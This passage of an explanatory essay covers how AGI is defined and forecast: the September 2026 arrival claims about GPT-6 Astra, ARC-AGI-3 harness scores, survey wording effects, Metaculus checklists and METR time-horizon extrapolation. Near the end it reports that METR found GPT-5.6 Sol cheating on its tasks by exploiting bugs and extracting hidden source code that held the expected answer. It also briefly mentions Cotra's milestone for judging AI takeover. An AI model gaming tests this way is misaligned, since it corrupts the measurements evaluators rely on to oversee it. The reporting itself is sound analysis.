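The 16% depends heavily on the tiny positive number Fourati substitutes for scores of zero. Without a substitute, a single zero would make the whole geometric mean zero, because the scores are multiplied together. If he had counted GPT-5's memory storage as 1% of the human standard, its geometric mean would have been about 39%. He also notes that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a hard reasoning test on which versions of the model scored 10% to 18%. This is weak support, because percentages on different tests aren't necessarily comparable.

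More usefully, he considers how a small improvement would affect each measure. He imagines a successor to GPT-5 that differs only in scoring 30% rather than zero on memory storage. On the published scores, this would raise the ordinary average from 57% to 60% and the geometric mean from zero to about 54%. The same change would look like slow progress on the first measure and a leap on the second.

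Hendrycks and colleagues use the ordinary average but warn against relying on it. A system that scores zero on memory storage could still score 90% overall despite being badly impaired, so they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores. They also describe "capability contortions", in which developers use a strength to cover a weakness. One example is feeding a model huge amounts of text in each session because it can't remember earlier sessions. They think people who mistake such workarounds for broad ability will misjudge when AGI will arrive.

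### The arrival claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, called the release the beginning of the AGI era. When reporters asked whether the model could signal the arrival of AGI, he answered, "I think it might be about this model," according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). He was more definite in an interview, saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

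A few days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that "AGI has arrived". Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, reports that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell processors, with 400,000 more on the way. It was Huang's second such declaration of the year. He based the first on the popularity of AI agents, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. Both men gain if customers believe them, which doesn't make them wrong but is a reason to ask what evidence would have led them to say the opposite.

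The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* on 10 September 2026. The paper notes that neither man gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. Until April, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft required any formal declaration of AGI to go to a panel of experts. By September, there was no announced procedure of that kind for a claim such as Brockman's.

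The AGI Society therefore compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over the decades. They range from Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, to a test that requires a robot to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Another is a list of ten tasks by the AI critic Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who would consider success at eight strong evidence of generality. Marcus cited this list in his reply to Huang.

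The comparison is incomplete because Astra had not taken many of these tests. For the imitation game, the AGI Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. OpenAI's own figures for Astra range from 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, to 41.4% on AutomationBench. Some of that gap may reflect differences in the tests' difficulty, so it is only a rough sign of uneven ability.

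Within days of the claims, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. A stronger internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had helped to formalise and check it. The result is evidence about OpenAI's research as a whole, but the AGI Society rightly declined to count it as an ability of Astra's. The case made the ambiguous plural "systems" in the Charter a practical problem.

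*Levels of AGI* offers a rough check on the claims. An AI at the 50th percentile of a profession, the threshold for the Competent level, should win about half of its blind comparisons with randomly chosen members of that profession. By February 2026, AI had won more than half of its comparisons on GDPval's desk tasks, which suggests a Competent level for that kind of work. On the freelance projects of the Remote Labor Index, even the best agent in November matched or beat the freelancer less than half the time. The best systems of 2026 therefore seem to be above the Competent threshold on some tasks and below it on others. Someone could defend the claim that Competent AGI has arrived by choosing favorable tasks, but the evidence doesn't support a claim of Virtuoso AGI, the level that corresponds to OpenAI's definition.

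### Two ARC-AGI-3 scores for one model

The most discussed evidence about Astra came from ARC-AGI-3, a test by the ARC Prize Foundation. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) explains that the test puts an AI agent into unfamiliar games without instructions. The agent has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. The test thus measures how well a system learns something new, an ability that many definitions of AGI require.

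ARC Prize ran Astra with two different harnesses, the software that shows a model the state of the game and carries out its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both results.

| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| What the model keeps between requests | Notes that it chooses to keep | Its hidden reasoning, with long histories compressed |
| Score | 62.7% | 99.9% |
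| Cost of the run | About $26,000 | About $19,000 |

With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to none, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The same model scored 34 points lower on the standard harness with maximum reasoning. Much of its difficulty there seems to have come from losing track of its earlier thinking.

OpenAI had argued for the more generous conditions before Astra existed. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), OpenAI wrote that it was puzzled by the low scores of its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics. Letting the model keep its reasoning and compress long histories tripled the scores. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard got past the first level, but Sol completed all six with these settings.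 The argument has some force, because a person playing the game remembers why she made her last move, and a test that takes away some of this memory may underestimate what a model can do in normal use.

The case for the standard harness is that it tests every company's models under the same conditions. If each company uses its own software, nobody can tell how much of a difference in scores comes from the model. Press reports soon ran into this problem when they compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web, which had made this comparison itself, later pointed out that Sol's score came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, about eight times Sol's score, so the improvement was large even in a fair comparison.

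For a buyer who wants to know what Astra can do with OpenAI's software, the relevant score is 99.9%, while a forecaster comparing models over time needs the 62.7%. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 99.9% and says that Astra has reached the test's ceiling. The adapter resembles the workarounds that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, since it helps a model keep its place within a long game, but the model may still remember nothing of that game a week later.

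Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize called it "a meaningful step change" in a comment that OpenAI published with the release. But ARC Prize also cautions against treating a perfect score on the benchmark as proof of AGI.

### AGI as a contested concept

More tests might not have settled the September dispute. Musser interviewed three researchers who have long worked on the subject for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, an article in Scientific American, and none of their arguments depends on Astra's exact test scores. Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI came with the first large language models, because a system that has mastered language can attempt an open-ended range of tasks. Joscha Bach objects that a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do from far less reading.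 Ben Goertzel, who had been using Astra, found that it saved him time but lacked a creative spark.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, explains such disputes using the philosopher W. B. Gallie's idea of "essentially contested concepts", terms from politics, art and morality that competent speakers keep applying differently because the terms mix description with praise. People can agree on every fact about a painting and still disagree about whether it is art. Aguilera Briones thinks "intelligence" shares several features with these terms. It expresses approval, it has many parts that people weigh differently, and rival groups use the dispute to their own advantage. He doesn't claim that it meets all of Gallie's conditions, but he predicts from the partial fit that evidence about what AI can do will not end the disagreement by itself.

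He tested this on the claim that current systems are AGI because they outdo a well-educated adult at many mental tasks, judging it by several families of definitions with evidence from 2024 and 2025.

| What the definition measures | Does the claim pass? |
|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Yes |
| Position on a scale such as *Levels of AGI* | No |
| A psychological profile, as in *A Definition of AGI* | No |
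| Efficiency in learning new skills | No |
| Replacement of human labour | Undecided for lack of evidence |
| Nothing, since the term is too empty to judge | No verdict |

Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did the scoring alone, and he acknowledges that others would need to repeat the exercise. The verdict on learning efficiency already looks dated. It relied on ARC-AGI tests on which the best competition entry of 2025 scored 24%, and Astra has since done better than the median person on most levels of the newest test. New evidence can therefore change the verdict within a family of definitions, but it can't settle which family to use.

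The comparison with art may also make the dispute look more hopeless than it is. Several participants have named abilities they find missing, such as lasting memory (Hendrycks and colleagues) and efficient learning (Bach). A system with both would remove some of the objections, even if new ones appeared. People can also agree on a cutoff for a vague term when they need to, as legislators do with the age of adulthood. Aguilera Briones responds that somebody then has to decide who sets the cutoff and who may revise it, and that a company that profits from an early or late declaration shouldn't do so alone.

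### Whether "when?" has an answer

These disputes suggest that AGI has no single arrival date, because different reasonable definitions give different dates. Ability rises by degrees on several dimensions, and a definition sets a level on each and a rule for combining the results. No property of the systems makes one choice correct, and Goertzel, who helped popularize the term AGI, calls the human level "an arbitrary point".

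A vague event can still have a useful date. No particular day turns a child into an adult, but the prediction "she will be grown up by 2040" is useful because reasonable standards of adulthood differ by only a few years. For AGI, how much this vagueness weakens a forecast depends on how far apart the dates are under different reasonable definitions. If AI went from Competent to Virtuoso in eighteen months, the choice of which level counts as AGI would hardly affect a plan for the 2030s. But if one ability lagged for a decade, as long-term memory might, that choice would matter more than most of the other assumptions in a forecast.

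A gradual scale can also have points where the consequences change sharply. A river rises by centimetres, but the town floods only when the water passes the top of the embankment. The automation of AI research could be a point like this, because AI systems would then be improving their own successors. Suppose that AI did part of this research instantly and people did the rest at their old pace. With half of the work automated, a project would take half as long. At 90% it would take a tenth of the time, and at 99% a hundredth. The automated share could rise smoothly while the pace of research shot up near the end. (Experiments take time to run, so the real curve would be flatter.)

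OpenAI treats recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, as a special point despite its continuum view. Its *AI progress and recommendations* raises the question of whether the whole field should slow down as it approaches systems capable of this. In another essay on OpenAI's website, the author expects, based on internal results, that the current speed of progress could continue into that stage.

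This is a good reason to forecast the automation of AI research, but not to forecast AGI, because the two may arrive years apart. Hendrycks and colleagues call an AI that can carry out all of AI research without people "Recursive AI", and say it could arrive before or after AGI. A jagged system might be superb at programming and experiments but unable to judge a tune or follow a film, so it could transform AI research while failing their test for AGI.

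Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 model put AGI around 2050, draws a similar conclusion in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. Early in 2026 she rejected the claim that Claude Opus 4.5 met OpenAI's definition, pointing out that it couldn't yet run a vending machine at a profit. But she thinks the argument over the word isn't very interesting and tries to avoid using it. She would rather ask when there will be a self-sufficient AI population. By this she means AI systems, with their chips, robots and power stations, that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

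Such a population would have to repair its power supply, mine quartz, make chips and eventually invent new technology. The milestone depends on both what people have built and what AI could do in principle, whereas Morris and colleagues count only potential. Cotra sees this as an advantage because she expects companies to automate their own supply chains within a couple of years of being able to. Anyone who doubts that disagrees with her about what will happen. She concedes that there will probably be a period when nobody can tell whether the few people still involved are necessary.

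Cotra's milestone suits her purpose of judging whether AI could take over the world, since an AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would destroy itself too. It would be of little use to a labour ministry, which needs to know about effects on jobs long before AI is self-sufficient. Cotra accepts that different purposes need different milestones.

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population may exist within five years of her writing, and more likely than not will within ten, by early 2036. Karpathy, a sceptic, expects AGI at about the same time, but Cotra's target is far more demanding. She suspects that many people who say AGI is already here would find her forecast crazy.

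## How the wording of a question moves the date

AI Impacts has run the closest thing to an experiment on how much a definition matters, by randomly assigning AI researchers differently worded questions about almost the same event. In its 2023 survey, researchers asked when all occupations would be automated gave a date 69 years later than those asked when all tasks would be.

### Tasks and occupations

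For the survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues wrote in October 2023 to researchers who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. They offered $50 for a response and described the subject only vaguely, so that people with strong views on it would be no more likely than others to take part. They received 2,778 responses, from 15% of the working addresses.

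Of these researchers, 1,714 gave forecasts for HLMI, which the survey defines as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another question, about full automation of labour, applies the same standard to every occupation, and 774 were asked it. For both questions, respondents were told to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service. They were also told to "think feasibility, not adoption", so their forecasts are for when such machines become possible, even if nobody uses them.

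Each respondent paired three years with three probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's points, averaged the curves, and reported the year in which the average reached 50%. If one researcher gives HLMI a 90% chance by 2047 and another gives it 10%, the average is 50%, although neither thinks the odds are even.

Every wave of the survey has shown a gap between the dates forecast for tasks and those forecast for occupations. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the 2016 wave, in which 352 researchers put full automation 122 years away. The 2024 dates come from Portfolio.

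| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | About 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The gap has shrunk since 2022, but it is still longer than most careers. The date for full automation is also much less stable than the HLMI date. It got later by about 26 years between 2016 and 2022, then earlier by 48 years over the next fourteen months.

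### Why the gap is hard to explain

A nurse's job consists of tasks such as drawing blood, keeping records and deciding which patient to see first. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do the nurse's job, and the same is true of any other occupation. HLMI therefore seems to imply full automation, so the probability of full automation by any given year should be at least as high as that of HLMI. In the survey, however, HLMI reaches 50% in 2047, while full automation doesn't reach 50% until 2116.

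A commentary on the survey, *ai impacts survey december 2023 edition*, questions whether the respondents expect people to have such machines and leave them largely unused for generations. During that time, AI would also be better and cheaper than people at AI research, so very capable AI systems would be working on any remaining obstacle to automating a job.

Grace and colleagues call the result surprising and don't know what causes it. One possible cause is the order of the questions. Before dating full automation, respondents had to date the automation of four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and name a job they expected to be among the last automated. One job that is hard to automate is enough to delay full automation, so respondents who had just thought of one may have chosen a later date. They most often named jobs in computing and mathematics (91 answers),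 ahead of science (77) and healthcare (56). They may have judged their own field hard to automate because they know its difficulties best.

Respondents may also have misread the question. Some may have thought about when employers would replace people, despite the instruction to ignore adoption. Others may have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks".

The instructions also differed, because only respondents to the HLMI question were told to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", such as a world war might cause. This assumption can matter a great deal to a forecaster who is very unsure of the date. Suppose Ana and Ben, the invented forecasters who both had a median of 2040, had made this assumption and now drop it. They allow for a 25% chance of a disruption that prevents AGI altogether, so their probability of AGI by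 any given date falls by a quarter. Ana's median moves to about 2044. Ben's moves to about 2059, because his probability rises more slowly and takes many more years to make up the loss.

Similarly, the survey's two questions are ten years apart at the 10% mark, with 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for full automation, but 69 years apart at 50%. Where the curves are nearly flat, a modest difference in probability moves the median by decades. This makes the gap less dramatic than it looks, but it doesn't explain why full automation comes later. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts still finds the size of the gap unclear in the fourth wave. AI Impacts could test the effect of question order by giving the list of jobs to the HLMI group too.

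### Three meanings of HLMI

The RAND review makes the gap look more reasonable than it is. The survey's HLMI question asked about every task, and its question about full automation excluded adoption. Sarma and colleagues instead describe the survey's HLMI as AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and they write that full automation requires economic deployment. Under those definitions, it would make sense for the surveyed researchers to give an early date for HLMI and a late one for full automation, because the first would be a modest ability and the second its use throughout the economy.

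The confusion is understandable because researchers have used the abbreviation HLMI for several targets. Sarma and colleagues give the version from an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. A third version, from a 2019 survey of AI researchers, appears in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022).

| Survey | How much work machines must do | Whom they must match or beat |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Every task | Human workers, on both quality and cost |
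| Müller and Bostrom | Most professions | A typical human |
| *Forecasting AI Progress* | More than 90% of economically relevant tasks | The median person paid to do the task in 2019 |

The 2019 version settles several points that the Charter definition leaves open. It takes its tasks from O\*NET, an American database of occupations, defines what share of them counts as "almost all", and compares machines with paid workers in a specified year. It also lets machines do the tasks "collectively", so a group of specialised systems would qualify. Forecasts for this target and AI Impacts' target could appear in the same chart as "HLMI", even though only the second requires machines to do the last 10% of tasks, which may well be the hardest.

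### Asking for a year or for a probability

The format of the answer also affects the date. Grace and colleagues asked half of the respondents for the years by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The other half received fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and gave a probability for each. (For HLMI the last period was 40 years. This was a slip in an earlier survey, which the team kept so that the results would stay comparable.)

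Researchers who chose years gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, 17 years away, while those who chose probabilities put the same chance at 2057, 34 years away. The question format had the same effect in earlier waves of the survey. A respondent who sees "40 years" may take it as a hint that HLMI could take that long, but the survey can't show whether this happened. Nobody knows which format is more accurate. AI Impacts gives them equal weight, so its published date of 2047 combines two quite different answers.

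| Comparison in the 2023 survey | Difference in the date for a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| Asking about occupations instead of tasks | 69 years later |
| Asking for probabilities instead of years (HLMI) | 17 years later |
| Asking in 2023 instead of 2022 (HLMI) | 13 years earlier |
| Asking people who took their first degree in Asia instead of elsewhere (HLMI) | 11 years earlier |

ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, but the HLMI date changed less between the surveys than it did between answer formats. The change over time still seems real, since even the format that produces later dates put HLMI 34 years away in 2023, compared with 37 years for the combined formats in 2022. The 2023 survey covered more venues, but researchers from the two original venues had very similar opinions to the rest.

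Forecasts for specific tasks changed much less. Across the 32 tasks that both surveys asked about, the expected dates moved only one year earlier on average, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later. This is odd, because HLMI is the ability to do every task, yet its date moved 13 years. Answers about all tasks at once seem to reflect the general mood about AI more than answers about a particular skill do.

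Dates for specific tasks can still be very inaccurate. Respondents estimated that AI would solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in 27 years, in 2050. If OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem is correct, that estimate was 24 years too late.

In its *FAQ* on the survey, AI Impacts complains that people underestimate the survey's robustness because they misunderstand its method. The random assignment and large sample make it a good record of what researchers answered. But Grace and colleagues themselves treat the wording effects as evidence that the answers may be inaccurate, since an accurate forecast shouldn't depend on such details. They also mention a more extreme case, in which college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how they were asked.

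### A median that assumes AGI will arrive

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its expert panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The panel's median date for AGI was 2050, on the condition that AGI arrives before 2100. The panel thought that condition was 80% likely to be met, so the implied chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40% (0.80 × 0.50).

The overall chance reaches 50% in the year when the conditional curve reaches 62.5%, because 0.80 × 0.625 = 0.50. If the curve rose steadily from 50% in 2050 to 75% in 2070, that year would be 2060. The 75% figure for 2070 is invented, but any plausible curve puts the overall median some years after 2050.

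The 40% is approximate, because multiplying a group's medians doesn't always give the median of the members' individual products. The three panelists below are invented, but they have the same medians as the real panel.

| | Chance before 2100 | Chance by 2050 if before 2100 | Chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First panelist | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| Second panelist | 95% | 50% | 47.5% |
| Third panelist | 40% | 20% | 8% |
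| Median | 80% | 50% | 47.5% |

Multiplying the two medians gives 40%, but the median of the panelists' own answers is 47.5%. The institute could avoid this problem by calculating each panelist's chance for 2050 before taking the median.

Definitions don't explain every difference between the dates. The panel's target excludes occupations that are mainly physical, so it should be easier to reach than HLMI. Yet the panel's conditional median is 2050, eight years later than AI Impacts' date of 2042. The panel also answered more than a year later, when many other forecasters had moved to earlier dates. Some of the gap may arise because the milestone counts as reached only once most panelists agree that it has been. The panel also includes economists and other specialists, who may expect slower progress than AI researchers do.

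### Metaculus's checklists

Metaculus's two AGI questions date from 2020. Each requires a single system to pass four tests. The system must also be able to do things like explain its answers, which rules out a bundle of separate programs.

| | "Weakly general AI" | "First general AI system" |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a typed Turing test at the level of the Loebner Prize's silver award | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, against judges who try to expose it |
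| Language and knowledge | Score at least 90% on a test of working out what pronouns refer to, such as WinoGrande | Score at least 75% in every subject and 90% on average on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects |
| Mathematics or programming | Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics part of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data | Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in the programming test APPS at the first attempt |
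| Game or physical task | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a complicated model car from instructions, using a robot body |
| Median in July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

Neither list has a criterion about jobs or money. A system could pass the harder list and still be unable to do most people's work. One that excelled at all desk work would fail if it couldn't assemble the car. This helps explain how Metaculus's date can be nearly ten years earlier than AI Impacts' date for HLMI, even though Metaculus's harder question includes robotics.

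AI has quickly come close to meeting some of these conditions. According to Sarma and colleagues, the best scores on MMLU rose from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% in 2024. Yet the forecast date for weakly general AI moved later during 2025 and 2026. Both questions were still open in late July 2026.

A likely reason is that the easier list is outdated. The Loebner Prize, a yearly Turing test contest, last took place in 2019. Companies train their models on huge amounts of internet text, which probably contains far more than ten SAT exams, so a model could be excellent at the mathematics and still break the rule limiting SAT exams in its training data. Someone also has to test a single system on the video game under the stated conditions, and a company gains little from doing so. Forecasters therefore have to predict what AI will be able to do, whether anyone will run these tests, and how strictly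 the judge will read the rules.

The date can also move later just because time passes. Suppose that in January 2025 a forecaster gives a 25% chance each to 2025, 2026, 2027 and all later years. Her median is the end of 2026. If 2025 passes without the event, she spreads that year's 25% equally over the other three possibilities, so each now has a one-third chance. Her median moves to the middle of 2027, although she has learned nothing about AI except that the event didn't happen in 2025. New benchmark records might move the date earlier, but only if they make the question's remaining conditions more likely to be met.

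A prediction of "AGI by 2027" that doesn't define AGI avoids relying on outdated tests, but nobody can score it. Under Agüera y Arcas's definition, it came true years ago, and 22.3% of the researchers in the Cybernews poll would say it already has. Under AI Impacts' definition, it would require machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people within about a year. Whoever made the prediction could choose between these definitions after seeing what happened. Metaculus's forecasters can't do this because its questions list the tests, though those lists may measure the wrong things.

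### Capability, deployment and social change

Forecasts can also differ because they refer to different stages in the spread of a technology. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three.

| Stage | When it begins | Example of a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A system with the ability first exists, perhaps only inside the company that built it | AI can do every task better and more cheaply than people (HLMI) |
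| Deployment | Widely used products or ways of working include it | AI actually does half of knowledge-work jobs |
| Social change | It measurably affects productivity, jobs, national security or international politics | AI changes society as much as the Industrial Revolution did ("transformative AI") |

Computer scientists usually forecast the first stage and economists the last. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045, and both predictions could be right.

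The gap between the stages could be long. In American manufacturing, productivity across the sector did not rise until two to four decades after factories began to adopt electricity. If companies began to adopt AGI in 2034 and the delay were the same, the gains would appear between 2054 and 2074. Sarma and colleagues warn against relying on this comparison, because software spreads much faster than electric motors and a capable AI might help companies adopt it. They point out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but this shows only that deployment can be fast. Factories had electric motors long before they reorganised their work to make good use of them, and a company can likewise give everyone a chatbot without reorganising its work.

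The choice of stage and definition can affect decisions as well as dates. In exercises that RAND ran in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

Sarma and colleagues conclude that definitions explain only some of the disagreement about dates. People with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions. In their view, the central dispute is whether larger versions of today's AI systems will be enough for AGI or whether it requires a new approach. Researchers in the Cybernews poll were divided on this even though they shared a definition. According to Playtech, 52.4% thought that AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought that current methods are enough, and 26.2% thought that they might be. About two thirds thought that AGI already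 exists or will within five years, so at least 18% must have held this view while also thinking that AGI requires a breakthrough.

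## From a trend line to a date

Survey dates change with the wording of the question, so many forecasters prefer to start from a measurable trend. The most widely used is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Forecasters extrapolate its growth to the length they think AGI, or a milestone on the way to it, requires. The calculation is simple, but reasonable choices for its inputs give dates several years apart.

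### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's test suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a program can check the result. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure.

First, METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts only, so if one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the task counts as four hours long. In the original study people had at most eight hours, according to a blog review of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

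An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, along which the chance of success falls as the tasks take people longer:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and k sets how steeply the curve falls. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, METR estimated time horizons of about 12 hours at 50% success and about one hour at 80%. A curve through both points has a k of about 0.56 and predicts 20% success on 144-hour tasks. The 144-hour prediction is an extrapolation, because only five of METR's tasks would take a person 16 hours or more.

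A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 12 hours. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Their chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance on every 12-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in METR's original test suite. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

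### The date formula

If the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, the date follows from this rule:

arrival = today + doubling time × log2(required horizon ÷ present horizon)

The logarithm is the number of doublings still needed. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, four doublings give 24, 48, 96 and 192 hours, so a work-month of 167 hours is just under four doublings away (3.8). A work-year of 2,000 hours is 7.4 doublings away.

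The doubling time depends on which models the forecaster includes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, estimated it at about seven months since 2019 and noted that growth might have sped up since 2024. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models with a larger set of tasks and found a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024 and about 196 days for the whole series since 2019.

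| Required horizon | Success rate | Doublings from Opus 4.6 | Date at 89 days per doubling | Date at 196 days per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month | 50% | 3.8 | January 2027 | Early 2028 |
| One work-year | 50% | 7.4 | Late 2027 | Early 2030 |
| One work-month | 80% | 7.4 | Late 2027 | Early 2030 |
| One work-year | 80% | 11.0 | October 2028 | End of 2031 |

All eight dates come from the same measurements of the same AI model, yet they span five years. For Opus 4.6, requiring 80% success instead of 50% adds about 3.6 doublings, which take ten months at the fast rate and nearly two years at the slow one. Requiring a work-year instead of a work-month happens to add the same delay. The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons varies from model to model. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, about 2.5 doublings below its 50% horizon.

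The choice of doubling time matters more for distant targets. It moves the forecast date for a 50% success rate on work-month tasks by about 13 months, and the date for an 80% success rate on work-year tasks by more than three years.

There are arguments for both rates. The recent one reflects the methods companies use now, while the longer-term one draws on more models and averages out short bursts. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, calculates that horizons have been growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, but expects the slower pace to return in 2026 or 2027 as one source of rapid gains diminishes.

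Extrapolating from Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon gives about 100 hours in November 2026 at the fast rate and about 32 at the slow rate. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) allows a rough check. It reproduces an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of 80,000 Hours, that the best available models could do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. If Todd means 50% success, his figure fits the slow rate, but it is also an extrapolation, derived from Anthropic's internal index of ability.

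### An uncertain starting point

METR's figure of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, and METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy." Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The ends of that range are 3.7 doublings apart, which equals 11 months of progress at the fast rate and two years at the slow one. Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had little evidence of the model's upper limit.

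Small errors matter much less. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from about 14.5 hours to 12. Using the corrected figure in the formula delays every date by three and a half to eight weeks.

METR (2026) ran into a much larger problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its usual agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden strategy. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. Counting cheating runs as successes raises the fitted curve, while counting them as failures lowers it. METR's estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated these runs.

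| Sol's 50% horizon | Doublings to one work-year | Date at 89 days per doubling | Date at 196 days per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.3 hours | 7.5 | April 2028 | Mid-2030 |
| 71 hours | 4.8 | August 2027 | January 2029 |
| More than 270 hours | Less than 2.9 | By March 2027 | By January 2028 |

The lowest and highest readings are more than 4.5 doublings apart. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, METR considered none of the readings a reliable measure of what Sol could do. METR had warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

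In September, METR (2026) tested the abilities of Claude Opus 5.5 on only five tasks, including a competition to train a small language model quickly and a test of judging arguments. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's newest update, followed on 20 November. METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays the findings from MIT Technology Review. Longer tasks should make the starting point of a forecast more reliable, but they can't show how long a time horizon AGI requires.

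### From computing power to the AI Futures model

Before METR published its measure, the best-known quantitative forecasts were based on computing power. Modellers estimated how much a developer would need to train a sufficiently capable system, then projected when someone could afford it. In her 2020 model, Ajeya Cotra based part of this estimate on comparisons with the human brain.

These models use the same arithmetic as the date formula. Suppose that computing power for training grows fourfold a year and that better software triples its productivity each year. "Effective compute", the product of the two, then grows twelvefold a year. If the modeller underestimates the requirement by a factor of a thousand, her date will be 2.8 years too early. Nobody had observed the requirement, so errors of this size were possible. Sarma and colleagues want independent teams to test such models as rigorously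 as climate and economic models.

The AI Futures Project's model, first published in December 2025, projects the growth of effective compute from trends in hardware and research labour, and uses METR's data to estimate how time horizons lengthen as that compute grows. The modeller then chooses the horizon that an automated coder would need, which determines the effective compute required. In the model, progress also speeds up as AI automates more of the research.

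In the first version, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was late 2029 and Eli Lifland's was early 2032. By April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues had moved these to mid-2028 and mid-2030. They had added METR's new measurements, and Kokotajlo had shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, while Lifland had shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo had also cut his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

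The date formula shows roughly how much each change matters. The table starts from an 80% horizon of one hour in February 2026 and counts a year as 2,000 working hours.

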